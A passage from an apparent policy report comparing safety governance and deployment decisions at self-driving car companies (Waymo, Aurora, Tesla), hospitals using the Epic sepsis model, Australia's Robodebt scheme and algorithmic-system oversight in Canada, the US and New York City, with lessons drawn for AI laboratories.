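Each method has an owner, who writes a report on the candidate release. A steering committee of senior technical and business leaders reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board then decides, and is accountable for the result. The same board approves the targets before each round of evaluation, so managers should find it harder to lower a target after seeing a disappointing score. A separate team documents the process in a safety case and looks for weaknesses.

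The board weighs the twelve results together, and no single criterion automatically blocks a release. Waymo does not try to combine all its risks into one number, which Favarò and colleagues regard as impossible at present. To account for dangers nobody has listed yet, staff track how quickly they are discovering new situations that could cause serious injury. If they keep finding them, the list of dangers is probably far from complete.

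The board also decides how to deploy a release. It can leave out difficult conditions such as dense fog, introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's total mileage, and divide the miles among cities according to how well Waymo understands each one. The cap limits the harm from an unknown fault, because a fleet that drives a tenth as far should have roughly a tenth as many crashes.

The paper leaves out the targets, so an outsider can see what Waymo measures but not how good a result has to be. OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk has much the same weakness. Waymo (2025) acknowledged that the industry had not agreed on how to show that a car is ready. Developers at several companies gave a similar account in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study, saying they found it harder to judge whether they had enough evidence for a release than to produce more.

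### Aurora's observer and Tesla's monitors

Aurora, which has also published the structure of its safety case, announced driverless commercial truck runs between Dallas and Houston on 1 May 2025. About two weeks later, it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, PACCAR, because the vehicle contained some prototype parts. Aurora maintained that the truck didn't need an observer to drive safely. PACCAR's request changed the deployment after Aurora's own process had approved it. An AI laboratory's cloud providers and large customers could put similar pressure on it, even if its safety framework allowed a deployment.

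Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a small number of cars, invited riders and an employee in the front passenger seat. The cars relied on cameras, without the laser sensors that Waymo uses. Texas did not then require a special state permit for driverless cars. The small fleet limited the possible harm, much as Waymo's mileage caps do. The employee was also a safeguard, but Uber's experience in Tempe shows how easily a person's attention can lapse when software does nearly all the driving. Tesla had published nothing comparable to Waymo's criteria, so outsiders could not judge what evidence would justify removing the employee.

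### Waymo's record

By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles without a human driver, less than half of the 275 million in RAND's calculation. But a fleet of 4,488 cars, the number Waymo recalled in November 2026, would cover the full 275 million in about 13 months if each car averaged 150 miles a day.

The evidence on injuries is already strong. Waymo publishes its crash counts alongside an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. Across the crash types it listed, Waymo had 111 crashes with a reported injury by March 2026, 83% fewer than the 645 expected for human drivers. The gap was widest at intersections (10 crashes against 262) and narrowest for rear-end crashes (57 against 102). Waymo calculates the comparison itself but publishes the underlying data so that outsiders can check it.

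A good average safety record can hide particular dangers. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software after its cars had driven past stopped school buses that had their red lights flashing. On 6 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents came after the date on which Waymo said the fix was fully in place. A growing fleet and a longer period would partly explain this, so the count doesn't show that the fix did nothing, but Waymo had clearly not solved the problem.

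Five days later, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that three cars had entered a construction closure near Burlingame, and that another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic in San Francisco. According to the DMV, cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo said the construction incidents had caused no collisions or injuries. It then paused freeway rides in its other markets. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that Waymo had now halted freeway rides in California over safety twice in 2026.

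Waymo soon issued two recalls, one for cars that entered closed freeway lanes and one for cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the recalls covered all of its cars. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the DMV's restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems.

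The DMV acted without waiting for an injury. California's AI law, by contrast, requires a laboratory that loses control of a model to report the incident only if someone is hurt or killed.

### Process, patience or regulators

Uber had hardly any formal safety process and Waymo has an elaborate one, which fits the view that written frameworks change decisions. Cruise fits that view less well, because GM told investors that Cruise had a safety management system and other procedures for finding and reducing risks, and Cruise had published its own safety report in 2022. Having a written process therefore doesn't explain the difference between Cruise and Waymo, though Waymo may have followed its process more strictly.

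Regulation also explains little of the difference between Cruise and Waymo, because both answered to the same Californian agencies. It may explain more about Uber, which tested in Arizona under very light rules, but Waymo built up its service there too without a comparable disaster. Regulators seem to affect what happens once a problem appears. California stopped Cruise's driverless service and Waymo's freeway rides. It also requires approval for expansion. In November 2025, Waymo obtained the DMV's approval for a larger operating area and then had to file with the state's utilities commission.

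Patience seems to explain the difference between the companies better than money alone, since GM spent billions on Cruise. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a driverless service to the general public only in 2020. Uber cut its crews to run more cars, and Cruise tried to enter several cities within about a year of launching in its first. A process is more likely to change a decision when the company can accept the delay it requires.

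Luck also played a part. Cruise had driven more than five million miles before it first injured a pedestrian, and that crash began with another driver's mistake. Nobody knows how Waymo's 2023 software would have handled the same situation. Three companies are too few to separate these causes, especially since Uber and Cruise are famous because of their crashes.

Favarò and colleagues mention that single events have blocked entire deployments and restricted active ones, but they give no dates or details. Waymo could provide better evidence by publishing those cases with the planned launch dates, which would let outsiders see whether its Safety Board had changed managers' plans.

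### Harms that have never occurred

Some lessons apply directly to AI laboratories. Uber's case shows the danger of removing safeguards one at a time when nobody is responsible for the combined effect. Cruise's case shows that a company can lose permission to operate because of what it fails to tell regulators. A laboratory can also set its targets before seeing test results, as Waymo does.

The statistics carry over much less well. Car accidents caused about 70 reported injuries for every death in 2013, so a falling injury rate is some evidence that deaths will fall too. Nobody knows how many jailbreaks or unauthorized actions to expect for each AI catastrophe, or whether the two rise and fall together.

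Limiting the size of a deployment also protects less against misuse of an AI model than against car crashes. A single car can kill only a few people, so a mileage cap limits both the number of crashes and the total harm. Giving a model to 50 customers instead of a million makes misuse less likely, but it doesn't limit the damage if one of the 50 uses the model to start a pandemic.

Delay has downsides for both self-driving cars and AI models. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* presents the case for allowing imperfect cars on the road, partly because they would improve faster with more driving. People can judge that argument against the known death toll from human driving, and Waymo's injury record strengthens it. For an AI model that might cause an unprecedented disaster, people can estimate what would be lost by waiting, but they have no accident rate to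 compare with that loss.

Waymo's method of monitoring unknown dangers may be the most useful one for a laboratory to copy, because it doesn't require a catastrophe to have happened. A laboratory could record how often its testers find a new kind of serious misbehaviour and restrict access while that rate stays high. Even a low rate would give only limited reassurance. Waymo, for example, had driven well over 100 million miles before its cars' trouble with closed freeway lanes led to a recall.

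## Hospitals and public agencies: adoption, warnings and cancellation

Hospitals and government agencies mostly use AI and simpler automation whose mistakes are frequent and ordinary, such as missing an infection or miscalculating a debt. They can often measure these mistakes before using a system, because they hold records of past patients and claims. This makes them a good test of whether organizations gather evidence about risk when they can, and whether unfavorable evidence stops them from using a system.

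### Testing a model on a hospital's own patients

A hospital's predictive model typically uses electronic health records to estimate each patient's chance of some event, such as a dangerous infection. A model that works well in one hospital can do badly in another, because the patients differ or the staff record things differently. A hospital can check for this by running the model on past records, or on current patients without showing anyone the results, and comparing the predictions with what happened.

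Many hospitals use predictive models without testing their accuracy on local data. A 2025 *Health Affairs* study by Nong and colleagues covered 2,425 US hospitals. Among those using predictive models, 61% tested them for accuracy on local data and 44% tested them for bias, according to *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, a paper on evaluating AI in healthcare. Well-resourced health systems tested more often than rural hospitals and hospitals serving deprived areas.

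The patients of a small rural hospital are probably less like the ones a vendor used to develop its model. Such hospitals therefore have the most reason to test the model, but they seem to do it least. This is more likely due to a lack of money and staff than to indifference, because testing takes people who can extract and analyse the data.

A hospital could also test one model and adopt ten others without testing them. A later survey, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, accounted for this by counting a type of evaluation only if the hospital had done it for most or all of its predictive AI. But a hospital that tested a model, got a poor result and adopted it anyway would still count as having evaluated it.

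### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it accounts for about 1.7 million adult hospital stays a year in the US, and research has linked each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, built a model into its software to warn staff early, and it became one of the most widely deployed models of its kind. The first version used the same fixed formula at every hospital.

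In 2021, an outside validation found that Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63, far below the performance Epic had advertised. The AUROC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1.

The number of sepsis cases a model misses depends on the score a hospital sets for triggering the alarm. Suppose that the scores of patients with and without sepsis follow bell curves of equal width, and that the hospital accepts false alarms for 20% of the patients without sepsis. A model with an AUROC of 0.63 would then catch about 35% of the patients with sepsis, and one with an AUROC of 0.87 would catch about 77%.

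*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that several outside validations of the first version produced results from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin flip, to 0.83. Some of that spread may come from differences in how researchers define sepsis and count predictions. Still, a hospital that relied on Epic's figures could not know where in that range its own results fell.

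In November 2022, Epic released a second version, which it trains on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* examined 227,091 hospital stays at four US health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92. These scores are a large improvement, but performance varied a good deal between institutions and most alerts were false.

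A model with a good AUROC can still produce mostly false alerts because sepsis is uncommon. If 5% of 1,000 patients develop it, a model with an AUROC of 0.87 and the alarm setting above would correctly flag about 39 patients and wrongly flag 190. About one alert in six would be right, and staff who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore the alerts.

Hospitals had approved the first version even though a test on old records could have revealed its weakness. Outside researchers published evidence of that weakness only after the model was in wide use. Epic's second version followed those studies, which suggests they had some influence, though Epic may have had other reasons to improve the product. Training on local data helps even hospitals that do no testing, but the study of the four health systems still recommends local testing.

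### How Robodebt's legal warning disappeared

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple automation, with no machine learning. A computer took the yearly income that employers reported for a welfare recipient, spread it evenly over the fortnights in the period, and compared the result with what the person had declared. The scheme is relevant here because its decision record is unusually complete. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, could trace a warning from one draft to the next. It obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), which reprints the inquiry's overview.

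The law based benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging the year's income gives A$500 for every fortnight, so the person appears to have hidden income while on benefits. Recipients owed a debt, and possibly a 10% penalty, unless they could show that the figures were wrong, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier.

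Staff at the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had previously investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year. The department now planned about 867,000 reviews covering three past years, with as little human involvement as possible.

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, warned that averaging might not be consistent with it. That year, Human Services found that just over 95% of the debts it analysed differed when calculated by averaging rather than manually, according to an official summary of the inquiry's report released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

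The legal warning reached a minister and then disappeared:

1. In January 2015, Human Services removed every reference to averaging, and to the need for new legislation, from a draft briefing for ministers. Social Services objected, and the final version again warned that the law would have to change.
2. On 20 February, the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed the briefing. He agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary changes to policy and law.
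3. By 3 March, the draft proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. The version that went to Cabinet did not openly mention averaging and promised "no change to how income is assessed".
4. On 25 March, a Cabinet committee approved it.

The plan had barely changed. It still involved the same number of reviews, and its expected savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. The Royal Commission therefore did not believe that anyone closely involved could have thought the plan no longer used averaging.

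The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (March 2026) found that Mark Withnell, a senior Human Services official, had intentionally misled Social Services staff by telling them that the scheme would not use averaging. It cleared four other people, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct. The Royal Commission had concluded that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to make an obvious inquiry. The anti-corruption commission disagreed because his portfolio had 51 proposals in that budget, and it thought a minister with that workload would rely on his department's assurances.

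If that is right, having a publicly accountable minister gave little protection, because Morrison depended on officials to tell him what he was deciding.

### Why later warnings failed

The scheme continued for more than four years, despite warnings from inside and outside the government.

| Date | Warning | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2015 | In a pilot, about 60% of people did not respond, far more than planners had assumed | A draft briefing on the results did not go to the department's head |
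| 2016 and January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, reported that staff lacked the information to check debts properly | The Royal Commission found that the department's head failed to engage with her concerns |
| January 2017 | The department's acting head asked for legal advice on averaging | Staff stopped preparing it |
| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme | His April report found that its rules met legal requirements |
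| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice concluded that averaging was not permissible | Social Services never had it finalized |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that averaged income alone could not establish a debt | The government stopped relying on it in November |

The Royal Commission found that the department's permanent head had ordered staff to stop work on the January 2017 advice because she was concerned it might reveal that the scheme was unlawful. The anti-corruption body later cleared her of corrupt conduct.

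The Ombudsman's investigation may have done more harm than no investigation would have. Social Services gave him new in-house advice that supported averaging as a last resort. When he pressed for earlier advice, officials gave him the 2014 warning but falsely told him that the scheme had since changed. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was lawful. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

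A tribunal also set aside some individual debts because income averaging could not prove them. Human Services corrected those cases, did not refer them for possible appeal, and kept averaging everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not easily learn about them.

Two court cases finally forced the government to make a decision, because losing either would have produced a public ruling against the whole method. It agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled A$1.751 billion in debts.

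Robodebt fits the view that formal procedures mostly record decisions made on other grounds. Cabinet's checklist included a question on whether the proposal needed legislation, and officials gave the answer that let the scheme proceed. This is a severe form of decoupling, because the procedure existed but the information in it was false.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission thinks it "very likely" that, if officials had first sought competent independent legal advice, Cabinet would have rejected the scheme or approved it only after a change in the law. This assumes that officials would have described the scheme honestly to the lawyers. Officials who left averaging out of a Cabinet proposal could also have left it out of their instructions to a law firm.

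The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended a simpler protection: attaching any existing legal advice on the need for legislation to the proposal. Under this rule, ministers would have seen the 2014 warning without asking for it. The government had put the rule into effect by February 2026. An AI laboratory could similarly send its directors the safety team's original assessment along with management's summary.

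### Why agencies cancel systems

In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues identified 61 cases, including Robodebt, in which a government had cancelled, paused or banned an automated system. They asked experts in several countries for examples and searched press reports, government documents and websites, mostly in 2020. They then studied 12 cases in more depth and interviewed 23 people. Policing and law accounted for 32 of the 61 cases, partly because many cities had banned facial recognition.

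A case could have several reasons, so the numbers below add up to more than 61.

| Source of the pressure | Reason recorded | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the government | Doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Inside the government | Concerns about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Inside the government | Procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Official review | Critical report by a government body | 12 |
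| Politics | Political intervention | 8 |
| Outside pressure | Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Outside pressure | Critical press investigation | 24 |
| Courts and legislation | Legal action, including nine bans by city councils | 19 |
| Supplier | Company withdrew the system | 3 |
| Other | Other reasons | 5 |

Half of the cases involved an agency's own doubts about whether the system worked, but this is limited evidence for internal judgement because the doubts often appeared alongside outside pressure. An agency criticised in the press may also prefer to announce that a system was ineffective rather than unfair. Official reviews were rarely the only pressure either, as nearly all the cases with a critical government report also had critical press coverage.

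Only ten of the 19 cases in the legal category were lawsuits or other legal challenges. Most of the challengers were people the systems had harmed, or groups such as unions and civil liberties organizations. The other nine cases were bans by city councils, usually after years of campaigning.

Governments usually cancelled AI systems after putting them into use, when the systems could already have harmed people. They stopped 31 at that stage, nine after a pilot and three during development. Those 31 make up 72% of the cancellations, excluding 18 bans or moratoriums imposed in advance.

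These figures probably exaggerate the importance of protest and the press, because Redden and colleagues looked for cases in public sources, where quiet cancellations rarely appear. They also didn't count the systems that governments kept, so the study can't show how often criticism fails.

In at least one of their cases, a review worked before full adoption. The German state of Baden-Württemberg invited outside experts to evaluate PRECOBS, a crime prediction system, while it was still on trial. The experts' findings informed the state's decision not to adopt it. Because the state had asked for the review before committing, it could accept a bad result without admitting to a failed programme.

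### Canada's impact assessments

Some governments now require a formal assessment before deployment. Since 2019, Canada has required federal bodies to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that make official decisions or help staff make them. The assessment examines a system's effects on matters such as rights and fairness, then assigns an impact level. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision (*Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026). Since 2023, departments have also had to publish the assessment and the findings of a peer review before launch.

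No Canadian assessment is publicly known to have stopped a deployment. Such a case would be hard to detect, because a department that abandoned a system after a worrying draft assessment would have no duty to publish it. The assessments may also improve systems that go ahead. But the basic requirement is to complete and publish an assessment, whatever the result.

Requiring a human decision at the higher levels is a constraint, but it does not ensure that the decision is lawful. In 2017, the Australian government added a manual step to its Robodebt scheme before the system could calculate a debt by averaging. The scheme continued for more than two years afterwards because the person doing that step applied the same unlawful method.

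It also matters who carries out the assessment. IT departments often conducted the early Canadian assessments, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, and a government official suggested that technical staff may be poorly equipped to judge effects on legal and human rights. Later assessments drew on a wider range of staff. Nearly half of the published assessments cover systems at the immigration department, so experience with the process is concentrated there.

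The Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* proposes that the responsible senior official approve each assessment before publication. This would make a named person responsible for the judgement, as supporters of accountable judgement want. But that official may also be the person who most wants the system, so approval by someone outside the programme would be a stronger check.

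Canada has also published a register of government AI. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in the first version, from November 2025. Only 42 of more than 200 federal organizations appear in that version, and 86% of the systems are for internal use. Some entries describe a system as a pilot or an experiment, some stress reliability, and others mention no risks or limitations, even for tasks such as classification, where errors are inevitable.

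The register therefore helps people find out that a system exists, but often gives them little basis for challenging it. Das and colleagues warn that such registers could turn accountability into a compliance exercise. Departments could avoid this by including in each entry the system's error rate, the date of its last test and any use they considered and rejected.

### Waivers in Washington and audits in New York

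US federal agencies have a similar duty. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House's budget office required them to test "high-impact" AI and assess its effects before using it, and to stop using systems that could not meet the requirements. But an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for example if it would seriously obstruct important work.

A waiver is useful evidence because it shows where the rule would otherwise have been an obstacle. Agencies also publish inventories of their AI systems, but a system's disappearance from an inventory would not prove that an assessment had stopped it, since agencies also drop software because it is old or expensive. The inventories would test the rule much better if agencies listed the systems they had rejected after an assessment, with the reason.

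New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021. Since July 2023, the law has required employers to get an independent bias audit of automated tools they use in hiring. A central measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.6.

The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also leave auditors to work out how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Employers can exclude some past data if they disclose doing so. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also found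 problems with data reliability and with which groups the audits covered. They run an auditing firm, so they have an interest in more thorough audits, but they have also seen how the law works in practice.

No audit under the law is publicly known to have made an employer drop a hiring tool. Compliance is also hard to judge, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law. When an employer has published no audit, an outsider can't tell whether it is breaking the law, uses no such tool, or has concluded that the law doesn't cover its tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), cited in *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), names this problem in its title.

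The city could remove much of this ambiguity by requiring every employer that uses hiring software to publish either an audit or a short explanation of why it does not need one. Regulators could then challenge the explanation, which they cannot do while the employer's decision stays private.
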